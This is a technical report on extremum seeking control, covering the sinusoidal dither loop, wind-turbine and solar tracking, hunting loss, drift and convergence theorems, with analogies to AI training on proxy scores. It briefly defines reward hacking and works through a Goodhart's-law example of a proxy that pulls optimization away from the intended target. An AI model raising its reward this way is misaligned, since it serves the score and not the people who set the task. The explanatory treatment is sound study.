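# Lessons from extremum seeking control for agents that optimize a single measured signal

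## How an extremum seeker works, and what it measures

Extremum seeking is a method of automatic control that finds the input at which a machine performs best when nobody has a reliable model of the machine. The controller makes a small, regular change to its input, records how one measured number responds, and shifts the input in whichever direction raises that number. (It can also minimize a number by shifting the other way, but the maximum case is enough here.) The idea goes back to 1922, when the French engineer Maurice Leblanc described a way to keep power flowing efficiently to an electric tram. *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010* (Tan, Moase and colleagues, 2010) lists many applications since then, including car engines, bioreactors, solar panels and particle accelerators.

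The method matters outside control engineering because many other systems, including AI systems in training, improve by trial and error on a single score. Control theorists have proved much about when this kind of search succeeds and where it stops, for a system described by three short equations. How much of this applies to more complicated agents depends heavily on what the score measures.

### A wind turbine with worn blades

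In moderate wind, a turbine's operator wants as much power as the rotor can extract. The share of the wind's power that the rotor captures depends on the tip-speed ratio, the speed of the blade tips divided by the speed of the wind. That share rises to a single peak as the ratio increases, then falls. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory publishes a computer model of a 5-megawatt turbine whose rotor, with clean blades, captures at most 48.3% of the wind's power, at a ratio of 7.6.

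Dirt and erosion on the blades move the peak. Kumar and Rotea (2024), in *Real-time estimation of the optimal tip-speed ratio for controlling wind turbines*, simulated this turbine with damage to roughly the outer 30% of each blade. With dirty blades, the best ratio rose to 8.2 and the capture at that ratio fell to 43.1%. With eroded blades, the best ratio was 8.4 and the capture was 35.1%. A turbine that stays at 7.6 therefore loses roughly 1.4% of the available power when its blades are dirty and 3.5% when they are eroded, in addition to the loss from the damage itself.

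The operator of a real turbine does not have these curves, so Kumar and Rotea's controller searches for the new peak using only measurements of rotor power. It works with the logarithm of power, which keeps the search equally quick in weak and strong wind. For the first 500 seconds of each simulation, the turbine ran at a ratio of 7.6. Then the controller switched on and added an oscillation of 0.1 in each direction to the commanded ratio, repeating about every 39 seconds. It used the power readings to estimate which direction increased power, and moved the ratio that way. In the dirty-blade runs, the turbine reached the new optimum in under 100 seconds. Across all the runs, it captured between 0.5% and 3.4% more energy than a turbine left at 7.6, with the largest gains for eroded blades in light wind.

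These gains are modest, and the simulation made the task easier by giving the turbine's speed controller an accurate wind speed, which a real turbine would have to estimate. But the search itself needed no aerodynamic model of the damaged blades.

### The loop

Kumar and Rotea's controller is a fast modern variant that estimates the slope with a running least-squares fit. Coutinho, Oliveira and Krstić (2024) describe the simpler standard version in *Extremum Seeking Control for Scalar Maps with Distributed Diffusion PDEs* before extending it to harder systems.

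Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Write θ for its input. If the controller holds θ fixed and waits for the plant to settle, the measured output settles too, at a value J(θ). This function J is the measured signal, and its peak lies at some unknown input θ*. The controller stores a current estimate of that input, θ̂, and runs three equations at once:

θ(t) = θ̂(t) + a·sin(ωt)

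y(t) = J(θ(t))

dθ̂/dt = k · (2/a)·sin(ωt) · y(t)

The first adds the dither, a deliberate oscillation of amplitude a and frequency ω, to the estimate θ̂. The second is the measurement. In the third, the controller demodulates the measurement by multiplying it by a scaled copy of the dither's waveform, and an integrator accumulates the product into θ̂. The gain k sets how fast the estimate moves.

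Multiplying the output by the sine-wave dither shows which direction the peak is in. When θ̂ is to the left of the peak, J rises with θ, so the output rises and falls in phase with the dither. Their product is positive on average, and θ̂ increases. To the right of the peak, J falls as θ rises, so the output and dither are out of phase, their product is negative on average, and θ̂ decreases. At the peak, a push in either direction lowers the output by about the same amount. The output then dips twice in every dither cycle, the product averages to zero, and θ̂ stays where it is. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, explains Leblanc's method in much the same way, by the phase of the output relative to the dither.

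A little algebra gives the size of the push as well as its direction. For a small dither the output is approximately

y ≈ J(θ̂) + J′(θ̂)·a·sin(ωt),

where J′ is the slope of J. Multiplying by (2/a)·sin(ωt) gives

(2/a)·J(θ̂)·sin(ωt) + 2·J′(θ̂)·sin²(ωt).

Over one cycle, the first term averages to zero. The average of sin² is one half, so the second term averages to the slope, J′(θ̂). On average, the estimate therefore obeys dθ̂/dt ≈ k·J′(θ̂), which is gradient ascent. Near the peak, the slope is −h(θ̂ − θ*), where h is the curvature (how sharply J bends at its top), so the remaining distance to θ* shrinks exponentially at rate kh. Replacing the oscillating loop with its average needs justification, which Krstić and Wang supplied in 2000.

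The factor 2/a is there for convenience, since it cancels the dither amplitude in the average. Some work demodulates with the unscaled dither a·sin(ωt) instead, including an appendix by Oliveira and *Small-Gain Analysis of Robust Event-Triggered Extremum Seeking for Scalar Maps* (2026). The average is then a²/2 times the slope, so a smaller dither slows the climb.

The first term in the product averages to zero, but it can dominate the demodulated signal. If the output hovers around 100 and the dither moves it by 1, nearly all of the signal at any instant is an oscillation that carries no information about the slope. *Small-Gain Analysis* points out that this oscillation persists after the estimate reaches the peak. Only the integrator suppresses it, by adding up many positive and negative halves that cancel, and this works if θ̂ barely moves during one cycle. The dither must therefore be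 fast compared with the climb, but slow enough compared with the plant that the output can settle and reflect J. Many practical designs add filters around the multiplier, but Tan and colleagues remove them and find that the basic scheme still works.

Oliveira notes that for the simplest loop, the designer only needs to know whether the curve has a maximum or a minimum, which fixes the sign of the gain, and to choose a dither that is fast enough. The dither can be a sine wave, a square wave or random noise, as long as it averages to zero.

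### The measured signal and the intended target

Everything above concerns J, the signal the controller receives. The designer presumably has an intended target, T(θ), which the controller does not measure. If J and T differ, J is a proxy, a measured signal that stands in for the target.

Control papers seldom draw this distinction. Tan and colleagues state the objective as driving the plant to the extremum of its steady-state curve. Oliveira considers the algorithm successful if θ̂ converges to or near θ*, which is defined as the peak of the measured curve. In *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2021) say an advantage of this whole family of methods is that a controller can optimize an economic objective directly, without a precomputed setpoint, provided that someone can specify and evaluate the cost function. Oliveira describes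 extremum seeking as an answer to how a system can learn to do better "without first knowing what 'better' is". That is a fair description of the controller but not of the whole loop, because whoever chose the sensor has already decided what "better" means.

The assumption is reasonable for most of the machines in this literature, as when an operator wants power and measures power. The turbine is a less clear case. In a given wind, a tip-speed ratio of 8.4 means a rotor turning about 11% faster than at 7.6, and Kumar and Rotea caution that the effect of higher rotor speeds on further blade damage needs to be better understood. If the owner cares about energy over the life of the blades, T includes wear, but the J that the controller climbs does not. Nobody has shown that the peaks of T and J are far apart in this case, and the rotor power reading could not reveal it if they were.

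Control theory allows for a particular form of imperfect measurement. Tan and colleagues let the measured output differ from the plant's true output by a disturbance, provided the disturbance is uncorrelated with the dither. Averaging then removes it. A proxy's error may not average out, because it can depend on the input, which includes the dither.

An agent trained on a score is usually in the same position as the owner with the worn blades, and often in a worse one. People use the score because the real objective was impossible or too expensive to measure directly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it. People adopt the measure because it moves with the target under ordinary conditions, but optimization pushes the system towards conditions where the two may no longer move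 together.

A pair of parabolas makes the point concrete:

T(θ) = −θ²

J(θ) = −θ² + θ

The intended peak is at 0, the measured peak is at 0.5, and both curves have curvature h = 2. The measurement is the target plus a bonus of θ for larger inputs. With a dither of amplitude 0.1, the signals at four positions of the estimate are as follows.

| Estimate θ̂ | J at θ̂ | J when the dither is at +0.1 | J when the dither is at −0.1 | Slope of J | T at θ̂ |
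|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1.71 | −2.31 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.09 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the loop starts at −1 with a gain of k = 0.1. The distance to the measured peak shrinks at rate kh = 0.2, so the averaged estimate crosses 0 after about 5.5 units of time. Until then J and T rise together, and anyone checking the proxy against the target would have judged it excellent. The slope of J at 0 is still 1, so the estimate continues to 0.5, which raises J by another 0.25 and lowers T by 0.25. By the standards of the control literature, the controller has succeeded because it has found θ*.

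Climbing J can still improve T here. The run from −1 ends with T at −0.25, well above where it started, and a run from 1 improves T the whole way. The loop leaves T lower than it started only if it begins within 0.5 of the intended peak, where the system was already doing fairly well. J and T increase in the same direction everywhere except between 0 and 0.5, and the loop settles at the upper end of that interval.

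### Agents that improve a number by trial

This report concerns agents that improve one measured number by trying changes and continuing in the direction that helps. Control theorists have modelled a firm that adjusts its price while watching its profit as one such agent. Oliveira describes two competing firms that each add a small sinusoid to their price, multiply their own profit by the same sinusoid, and integrate the product. Neither firm needs to know the total demand or the other's costs, yet from suitable starting prices they approach the Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price.

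AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, are another case, and a basic training method for them has the same form as extremum seeking, with random noise in place of a sine wave. A simple agent might have one adjustable number μ and pick each action x at random from a bell curve centred on μ, with variance σ². The basic policy-gradient method changes μ in proportion to the reward multiplied by (x − μ)/σ², which is the random deviation divided by its variance. The extremum seeker multiplies its output by (2/a)·sin(ωt), which is the dither a·sin(ωt) divided by its mean square, a²/2. If the reward is a proxy, both methods estimate the slope of the proxy. When a trained system raises its reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, AI researchers call it reward hacking.

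Some of this likeness is superficial. Hauswirth and colleagues acknowledge that policy-gradient methods can be viewed as dynamical systems, but they leave reinforcement learning out of their survey, partly because it learns in separate episodes instead of in continuous feedback with a running plant. They also report that extremum seeking has been limited to systems with few inputs. Each input needs a dither at its own frequency, and the frequencies must not interfere. *Multivariable Gradient-Based Extremum Seeking Control with Saturation Constraints* (2025), for instance, requires that no two frequencies add up to a third.

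Training randomizes a large language model's outputs and scores them. It then uses the known structure of the network to calculate how each of the model's billions of parameters affected the chance of producing those outputs, so nobody has to dither the parameters one by one. Trial and error is confined to the step from output to score, because the trainer has no formula to differentiate for that step. Most such training stops before people use the system, whereas an extremum seeker on a working machine usually keeps probing for as long as the machine runs.

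## 1922 to the 1960s: hill-climbing machines, hunting and drift

For most of the twentieth century, engineers designed extremum seekers without a general proof that they would find the peak. They learned from working machines how much probing reduces output and what goes wrong when conditions change during the search.

### From Leblanc's tram to the chemical plant

Leblanc wanted to power a tram from an overhead line without contact. The coupling worked like a transformer with air instead of an iron core, and it passed the most power when the circuit was in resonance. But the air gap varied as the tram moved, which changed the inductance and put the circuit out of tune. Leblanc's solution was an adjustable inductance on the tram, with a mechanism that kept adjusting it towards maximum power.

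*Extremum Seeking Control* counts Leblanc's design among the earliest known implementations of the method. That is probably too generous, because Tan and colleagues found neither analysis nor a practical trial in Leblanc's paper, and they think it quite possible that nobody ever built the system. Still, the design already had the two essential parts of the modern loop, an integrator and a sinusoid used both to explore and to reveal the slope.

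Russian engineers did a good deal of work on the idea during the Second World War. In 1951 the American engineers Draper and Li published the first account in English, as far as Tan and colleagues can tell. They used the idea to set the ignition timing of an internal combustion engine. A spark that comes too early makes the burning gas push against a piston that is still rising, and one that comes too late wastes part of the gas's expansion. The timing that gives the most power lies between the two and shifts with the engine's speed and load.

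Other applications followed quickly. *Optimalization by peak-holding* (Dodd, 1964) lists a 1952 aircraft cruise control, meant to hold the best performance even when ice formed on the wings, and an extension to turbojets in 1957. Also in 1957, an engineer named White adjusted the steam flow to a catalyst bed to maximize the percentage of product, and described a commercial model of the controller.

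Designers disagreed mainly about how to probe. A peak-holding controller, the type Dodd studied, moves the input steadily in one direction and stores the highest output so far. When the output falls a fixed amount E below the stored peak, the controller reverses the input's direction.

A stepping controller moves the input by a fixed amount δ, waits for the plant to settle, and compares the new reading with the previous one. If the output rose, it steps again in the same direction; if not, it reverses. Skogestad (2025), in *Optimization Using Feedback Control*, calls this method by its current name, perturb and observe, and points out that it uses only the sign of the slope. Sinusoidal controllers like Leblanc's use both the sign and the size.

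By the end of the 1960s there were design rules for particular kinds of sinusoidal and stepping controllers. *Design of a single-input sinusoidal-perturbation extremum-control system* (Jacobs and Shering, 1968) derives equations for a sinusoidal controller whose plant has input disturbances, measurement noise and an output lag. *Simulation and Dimensional Analysis of a Stepping Extremum Control System* (Jacobs, 1969) gives design equations for a class of stepping controllers, obtained by simulating them with disturbance and noise. According to Tan and colleagues, the field lacked clear definitions and a systematic way to design a controller for a new plant. At least one researcher was already complaining about this in 1960.

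### Hunting loss

All of these controllers keep probing after they have found the peak, and every probe moves the plant off its best setting. Engineers called the resulting back-and-forth motion hunting. The aerodynamicist H. S. Tsien defined hunting loss as the gap between the best possible output and the actual output, averaged over one cycle of the search.

Close to its peak, almost any smooth curve is a parabola, so at a distance x from the peak the output falls short by about (h/2)x². The loss for each design then follows from how the input moves:

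- A peak-holder sweeps at constant speed between the two points where the shortfall reaches E. The average of a square over such a sweep is a third of its maximum, so the hunting loss is E/3, the figure that Dodd gives.
- A sinusoidal dither of amplitude a, centred on the peak, loses (h/2)a²·sin²(ωt) at each instant, or ha²/4 on average. That is half the maximum shortfall, because a sine wave spends more of its time near its extremes than a steady sweep does.
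- A stepping controller with a peak on one of its steps visits 0, δ, 0 and −δ in turn. It loses hδ²/2 at two of the four positions, so its average loss is hδ²/4.

With h = 2 and a step or dither of 0.1, the last two both equal 0.005. Halving the probe size cuts the loss to a quarter, which is a reason to use a very small probe.

Noise limits how small E can be. Dodd considers a measurement whose noise reaches N in either direction. The peak-holder's memory will eventually store a value that is N too high, and a later reading may be N too low. The output can then seem to have dropped by 2N when it has not changed. If E is less than 2N, the controller reverses at the frequency of the noise and stops searching. Even with a larger E, the controller reverses sooner than it should.

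Delay sets another limit. *Analysis of peak-holding optimalizing control* (Tsien and Serdengecti, 1955) assumes a simple lag on each side of the peaked curve and provides charts from which a designer can read the required input speed and the hunting loss. In *Investigation of an Optimalising Controller*, Luxat (1969) built a peak-seeking controller and ran it on a set of electrical machines. Because the measurement arrived late, the output had already fallen past the threshold when the controller reversed. The reading also kept falling for a while after the reversal, which could have triggered another one, so Luxat had to deactivate the controller for part of every cycle.

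Luxat's plant also provides an early example of checking a proxy against its target. The aim was to maximize the power that one machine, a metadyne, delivered to its load, but the controller measured the current drawn by the motor that drove the metadyne. Luxat first ran a load test, plotted power and current against the metadyne's voltage, and found that both peaked at the same voltage. Losses in the machines kept the current above zero when the power fell to zero, but a constant offset does not move a peak. The test was possible because Luxat could measure the delivered power in the laboratory.

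### The objection of 1958

According to *Extremum Seeking Control*, Taylor (1958) argued in *Problems of nonlinearity in adaptive or self-optimizing systems* that searching without a model would become impractically slow for a system with many adjustable parameters and several time lags. Adaptive controllers would therefore need more and more accurate models.

Skogestad's rule of thumb is to wait about three time constants after each step, where a time constant is the time a plant takes to complete roughly 63% of its response. If a chemical process has a time constant of one hour, the controller can take eight steps a day. A controller that tries ten inputs in turn would therefore adjust each one less than once a day.

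Sinusoidal dithers can probe all ten inputs at once, but the plant limits the highest usable frequency, so adding inputs packs the frequencies closer together. The controller must then average for longer to separate neighbouring frequencies, which slows the climb again.

According to *Extremum Seeking Control*, the prediction proved wrong, because industry still uses the method precisely where good models are missing. Some of the old barriers have also become research topics. In *Extremum and Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Delays and PDEs*, Oliveira, Krstić and Başar (2024) review designs for plants with delays, plants whose state varies across space, such as a heated rod, and networks of agents.

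Taylor was right about more than this suggests. Skogestad still describes the method as simple but generally slow. The modern remedy for a long delay is a predictor, which calculates what the plant will be doing after the delay. *Extremum Seeking Control* acknowledges that a predictor is always based on a model. For a single input the model is small, requiring little more than the length of the delay and an estimate of the curvature h, which the controller can get from a further demodulation. The training of large language models similarly relies on the known structure of the network to avoid the problem of many parameters.

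### When the optimum moves

Slowness matters more because the peak moves, as it does with ignition timing, iced wings and worn turbine blades. Following the peak is much of the reason for running the controller continuously.

Suppose that θ* increases at a constant speed v. On average the estimate still climbs the slope, so

dθ̂/dt = −kh(θ̂ − θ*).

Write e = θ̂ − θ* for the distance between the estimate and the peak. Since θ* itself moves at speed v,

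de/dt = −kh·e − v.

This settles where the right-hand side is zero, at e = −v/(kh). The estimate then moves at the same speed as the peak but stays v/(kh) behind it. With k = 0.1, h = 2 and a peak moving at 0.02 per unit of time, the lag is 0.1. The lag reduces the output by (h/2)(v/(kh))², or v²/(2k²h), which here is 0.01. This is twice the hunting loss from a 0.1 dither, and the two losses add.

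The loss grows with the square of the peak's speed, so a peak that moves three times as fast causes nine times the loss. The loss is also larger on a flatter curve. A given error causes less loss there, but the shallower slope makes the controller lag further behind the peak, and the longer lag outweighs that reduction. A higher gain shortens the lag, but only until θ̂ starts to move noticeably within one dither cycle, when the averaging no longer holds. A designer who knows the form of the drift, such as a steady ramp, can build it into the loop and remove the lag.

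This error is detectable because the slope estimate averages v/k, rather than zero, while the controller trails the peak. An engineer who sees a persistent slope can infer that the optimum is moving.

Drift leaves no such trace if it moves the intended target but not the measured signal. If the peak of T moves at speed v while the peak of J stays put, the loop rests on J's peak with an average slope of zero, and its distance from T's peak grows at speed v. The formula v/(kh) limits the error only for changes that reach the sensor. An agent trained on a score defined last year has the same problem if people's requirements have changed since.

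### When the signal rises by itself

Drift can also change the level of the signal without moving the peak, so the output may rise for reasons unrelated to the controller. A stepping controller handles this badly because its rule treats any rise since the previous reading as the result of its own last step.

Let the outside rise be r per step, and let the controller be at a distance x beyond the peak, still moving away. Its next step changes the reading by

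r − hδ(x + δ/2).

The second term is the output actually lost in the step. While r is larger than this term, the reading rises and the controller keeps moving in the wrong direction. It reverses when the midpoint of its step, x + δ/2, reaches r/(hδ).

With h = 2, δ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, that distance is 0.25. A controller that starts at the peak and happens to be moving right gets these readings:

| Step | Real effect on J | Outside rise | Change in the reading | Next move |
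|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 | same direction |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 | same direction |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | reverse |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | same direction |

The last step that looks like an improvement ends at 0.2. By then the reading has risen by 0.06, although the controller's own moves have lowered J by 0.04. The controller turns at 0.3, goes back through the peak to −0.3, and turns again, repeating this cycle for as long as the outside rise lasts. The average loss over the cycle is about 0.032, more than six times the ordinary hunting loss of 0.005.

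A smaller step makes this worse. Halving δ doubles the distance r/(hδ), because the outside rise more easily masks the effect of a smaller step. But smaller steps also reduce hunting loss, so a designer has to balance the two. Shorter waits between steps help, because less outside change accumulates in each, but the plant's own lag limits how short they can be. The controller turns only because a parabola gets steeper with distance. If the real curve levels off into a gentle slope, and a step down that slope lowers the signal by less than r, the controller never turns.

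A falling signal causes a different failure, because even a step towards the peak can lower the reading. The controller then reverses, but the step back lowers the reading too, so it reverses again. With the same numbers but r = −0.05, the controller shuttles between two neighbouring positions anywhere within about 0.25 of the peak.

Peak-holders have the same weakness as stepping controllers when outside causes raise the signal. If the input moves at speed u and outside causes raise the signal by R per unit of time, the stored maximum keeps increasing until the input is R/(hu) past the true peak. The output begins the drop of E that triggers a reversal only after that point.

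A stepping controller can correct for steady drift by reading the output at θ, at θ + δ, and at θ again, then comparing the middle reading with the average of the outer two. If the output rises by r between readings, the drift adds r to the middle reading and an average of r to the outer two, so it cancels and leaves only the effect of the step. By the late 1960s, designers were also using controllers that held the input constant for a while, measured how the output drifted, and subtracted the expected drift from the next test.

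### Why the sinusoid copes better

Sinusoidal demodulation makes a similar comparison in every cycle, between readings taken while the dither is high and readings taken while it is low. A slow rise in the signal adds to both.

If the outside rise is R per unit of time, the measurement becomes y = J(θ) + Rt. Demodulating it adds an unwanted term to the signal that drives the estimate:

(2/a)·R·t·sin(ωt)

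This term changes sign every half cycle, so it pushes the estimate back and forth without a lasting shift in either direction. But it also grows with t, so after a long enough rise the swings would be large enough to spoil the averaging.

The high-pass filter in the classic design deals with the growth. Such a filter blocks slow changes and passes fast ones. A simple one with cut-off frequency ω_H turns a steady ramp Rt into a constant, R/ω_H, once it has settled. The unwanted term is then

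(2R/(aω_H))·sin(ωt),

which averages to zero over each cycle and stays the same size however long the rise continues. The controller therefore remains near the peak with a small additional ripple, where the stepping controller wanders from one side to the other.

The filter does not reject outside changes perfectly. A ramp that suddenly starts or stops disturbs the loop until the filter settles again. The cut-off must be well below the dither frequency, or the filter will shift the phase of the response to the dither, and the controller uses that phase to estimate the slope. An outside change synchronized with the dither passes through both the filter and the multiplier, and averaging cannot remove it.

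### Clouds and gusts

Solar panels made the stepping controller's weakness a common engineering problem. In even light, a panel's power peaks at a single voltage, which changes with sunlight and temperature. Perturb and observe is one of the most common ways to track this peak. When a cloud clears, power rises whether the tracker raises or lowers the voltage, so the tracker keeps moving the voltage in the same direction.

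The power loss can grow quickly when the sky brightens faster. Suppose that a voltage 5% away from the best value loses 2% of the power, that the tracker moves the voltage by 1% of its best value at each step, and that the brightening sky adds 0.5% to the power between readings. In these units h is 16, and the tracker wanders about 3% from the best voltage before it turns, at which point it is losing 0.8% of the power. If the sky brightens four times as fast, the tracker wanders four times as far and loses sixteen times as much power at the turning point, about 12.5%.

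In *Extremum-Seeking Control Methods with Anticipative Action*, Kebir compared three new controllers with the standard perturbation method in laboratory tests on a real photovoltaic system under disturbance. The new controllers improved tracking efficiency by up to 30%, 20% and 15%. These figures are best cases, and slow tracking may account for as much of the difference as misread changes in light do. They still suggest that a tracker can perform much worse in unsettled conditions than its results under a steady lamp indicate.

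Wind is harder on a controller than sunlight, because the power in it grows with the cube of its speed:

P = constant · C(λ) · w³

Here w is the wind speed, λ is the tip-speed ratio and C is the share of the wind's power that the rotor captures. A gust that adds 10% to the wind speed adds 33% to the power. If the power curve of Kumar and Rotea's dirty-bladed turbine is roughly a parabola, the controller's own dither changes the power at the turbine's original setting by only about half a percent in each direction. Skogestad mentions wind turbines as a common use of perturb and observe, which compares one reading with the next and could easily treat an ordinary gust as a success.

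The logarithm that Kumar and Rotea's controller takes turns this product into a sum:

log P = constant + log C(λ) + 3·log w

The wind is now a separate term that raises or lowers the whole signal, and a probing controller can average out that kind of change. The slope with respect to λ no longer depends on the wind. With raw power, both the slope and the curvature grow with w³, so doubling the wind speed would multiply the rate of climb kh by eight. A gain that is safe in strong wind would then make the controller lag badly in weak wind.

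A stepping controller that used log P would still respond to a strengthening wind as if its last step had worked. The dither and the averaging reduce this misattribution, but turbulence that varies at about the dither frequency still gets through as noise. Combined with the logarithm, they were enough to produce the energy gains in Kumar and Rotea's simulations.

### Agents and outside changes in a score

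The stepping controller in the worked example goes wrong even if J is exactly what the designer wants to maximize. This happens because the controller compares two readings taken at different times and attributes the whole difference to the action it took between them.

An agent that makes a change, checks its score and keeps the change if the score has risen is also a stepping controller. Suppose an AI agent sets prices for an online shop in the weeks before Christmas, when sales would grow by 5% a week anyway. If a price change reduces sales by 3%, the agent still sees growth of about 2%, so it keeps the change and goes further in the same direction. The December record therefore shows an improvement after almost every decision. In January, when the seasonal trend turns downward, the agent undoes changes that were helping.

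The engineering remedies apply directly to the agent. For example, it could show the new price to a random half of the customers and the old price to the rest during the same week. The Christmas rush then raises sales in both groups, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the price.

Policy-gradient training has some of this protection built in. Its random deviations are independent of outside conditions, so the effect of an outside rise averages to zero, as it does with a sinusoid, though the rise still adds noise. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards, which serves much the same purpose as the high-pass filter. Several current methods for training language models go further and score answers to the same prompt against each other, so that an easy prompt does not make every answer to it look good.

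All of this depends on the probe being independent of the outside change. A sinusoidal dither runs on a fixed clock, and a training algorithm draws its deviations at random, but the probes of an agent that decides when to experiment may not be independent. If it tends to try bold changes when sales are about to rise for other reasons, subtracting an average baseline will not separate the effect of those changes from the outside rise.

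## 2000 to 2006: proofs of convergence and their conditions

From the 1970s, most adaptive control theorists worked on other problems. The first stability analysis listed in the survey by Tan and colleagues applied only to a very special scheme. In 2000, Miroslav Krstić and Hsin-Hsiung Wang published the first general proof that the classic sinusoidal loop converges, in *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems*.

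The work grew out of a US Air Force grant on instabilities in jet engines. In the grant's final report, *A Second Generation of Backstepping Designs and Robust Nonlinear Control of Aeroengines*, Krstić (1999) wrote that the work had revived a whole research area. His group tested the method on a compressor rig at Caltech, where the measured signal was the rise in pressure.

### The average of a quadratic signal

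The proof rests on the loop's average behaviour, which takes only a few lines to derive for a quadratic signal. As before, e = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the estimate. Write J* for the height of the peak, and

J(θ) = J* − (h/2)(θ − θ*)².

The controller applies θ̂ + a·sin(ωt), so the input is e + a·sin(ωt) away from the peak. The measurement is therefore

y = J* − (h/2)·e² − h·e·a·sin(ωt) − (h/2)·a²·sin²(ωt).

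Demodulation multiplies this by (2/a)·sin(ωt), which gives four terms. If e barely changes during one dither cycle, their averages are as follows.

| Term | Average over one cycle |
|---|---|
| (2/a)·J*·sin(ωt) | 0 |
| −(h/a)·e²·sin(ωt) | 0 |
| −2h·e·sin²(ωt) | −h·e |
| −h·a·sin³(ωt) | 0 |

The cube of a sine cancels over a cycle just as the sine itself does, so only the squared term survives. The integrator multiplies the result by the gain k:

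de/dt = −kh·e, which gives e(t) = e(0)·exp(−kh·t).

This is the rate kh that the small-dither approximation gave earlier. For a quadratic, the average is the same whatever the size of the dither.

In the pair of parabolas from the first section, T(θ) = −θ² and J(θ) = −θ² + θ, so h = 2 and θ* = 0.5. With a gain of k = 0.05, the rate kh is 0.1, and the error falls by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) every 10 units of time. A loop that starts at −1 then follows this averaged path:

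| Time | Estimate θ̂ | Distance from 0.5 | J at θ̂ | T at θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.05 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.003 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 |

At half the gain of the earlier run, the estimate takes twice as long (about 11 time units) to pass the intended peak at 0 on its way to 0.5.

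The real estimate also oscillates, because the terms that average to zero still move it within each cycle. The largest oscillation has an amplitude of about 2k|J|/(aω). With a = 0.1 and ω = 10, that is about 0.2 at the start, where J is −2, and 0.025 at the peak.

### The theorem of 2000

A real plant takes time to respond, so its output at any moment is not exactly J(θ). Krstić and Wang described the plant by an internal state x (its temperatures, speeds or pressures, for instance) that changes according to dx/dt = f(x, θ), with a measured output y = g(x). They allowed f to be almost any smooth function. Their theorem has three conditions on the plant:

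- For each fixed input θ, the plant has one equilibrium, x = l(θ), which varies smoothly with θ.
- Each equilibrium is stable. A plant that starts near it returns exponentially, and the same bound on the speed of return holds for every θ.
- The settled output, J(θ) = g(l(θ)), has a local peak at some θ*, where its slope is zero and its curvature h is positive.

The controller must also use a small dither that is slow compared with the plant, and its filters and integrator must be slow compared with the dither. If all this holds and the loop starts close enough to the peak, it converges exponentially to a small neighbourhood of the peak. The designer can make that neighbourhood as small as desired by reducing the amplitude, the frequency and the gain. (A published summary of the paper describes its size as inversely proportional to these quantities, which is the wrong way round.)

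The proof removes the fast motions one at a time. It first treats the plant as if it had already settled (singular perturbation), which turns the loop into a search on J, and then averages over the dither.

The real loop and its average can drift apart over time, so a proof that they stay close for a while does not by itself show that the real loop converges. In *Extremum Seeking (ES) is Practically Stable Whenever Model-Based ES is Stable*, McNamee, Nili Ahmadabadi and Krstić (2025) address this by restarting the comparison at regular intervals. Suppose that the estimate in the running example is within 0.1 of the peak. After 10 units of time, the averaged loop would be within 0.037 of the peak. If the dither is fast enough to keep the real loop within 0.063 of the average over that time, the real loop is still within 0.1 of the peak. The same argument then applies to every later interval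 of 10 units.

Some error remains if the peak is lopsided. Carrying the earlier calculation to a third-order term gives an average push of −h·e + (a²/8)·J‴ near the peak, where J‴ is the third derivative of J. The push is zero at

e = a²·J‴/(8h),

which lies on the side where the curve falls more gently. With a = 0.1, h = 2 and J‴ = 6, the offset is 0.00375, less than a twentieth of the dither's own amplitude. Reducing the dither reduces this offset, and *Exponential and Prescribed-Time Extremum Seeking with Unbiased Convergence* (2024) removes it altogether with a dither that shrinks to zero. In the parabolas the third derivative is zero, so the loop has no such offset. Its distance of 0.5 from the intended peak has nothing to do with the dither.

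### Fast plant, slower dither, slowest learning

Designers have more control over the separation of speeds than over the other conditions. In one example from their survey, Tan and colleagues simulated a plant with a time constant of 0.01 seconds and chose a dither that repeats every 0.63 seconds. Their lowest-risk settings still make the controller very slow. With a gain parameter of 0.001, the error near the higher of the plant's two peaks takes about 1,000 seconds to fall by a factor of 2.72, according to the averaged equation.

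Raising the gain tenfold made the estimate converge faster but also made it oscillate visibly. Adding filters around the multiplier suppressed much of this oscillation, even with the gain another ten times higher.

Only the plant's dynamics limit how fast the dither can be. If the output responds instantly, a faster dither makes the averaging more accurate. Outside the theorem's conditions, a loop can settle stably at a point that is not an optimum.

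The controller can follow a moving peak only if the peak moves more slowly than the controller learns. *A Model-Free Extremum Seeking Controller* (2025) uses a controller to track the moving optimum of a chemical reaction, and sets a minimum as well as a maximum on the controller's speed to limit how far it lags behind.

### Convergence from any chosen region

Krstić and Wang's theorem applies to loops that start "close enough" to the peak, without specifying how close that is. The distinction matters even for a parabola. Far from the peak, the output is roughly −(h/2)·e², and this large value dominates the demodulated signal. The loop then approximately obeys

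de/dt = −(kh/a)·sin(ωt)·e²,

whose solution is

1/e(t) = 1/e(0) + (kh/(aω))·(1 − cos(ωt)).

If e(0) < −aω/(2kh), the right-hand side reaches zero within half a dither cycle, so the error becomes infinite. In the running example with a = 0.1 and ω = 10, this happens when the loop starts more than about 5 below the measured peak. The estimate then moves so far within one cycle that the averaged equation, which predicts steady convergence, no longer describes it.

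Reducing the gain from 0.05 to 0.005 moves the danger point from 5 to 50. The error then takes 100 units of time, instead of 10, to fall by a factor of 2.72.

Tan, Nešić and Mareels (2006), in *On non-local stability properties of extremum seeking control*, proved that a designer can always make this kind of trade under somewhat stronger conditions. The plant must settle from every starting state, not only from nearby ones. The slope of J must also point towards θ* everywhere:

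J′(θ)·(θ − θ*) < 0 for every θ other than θ*.

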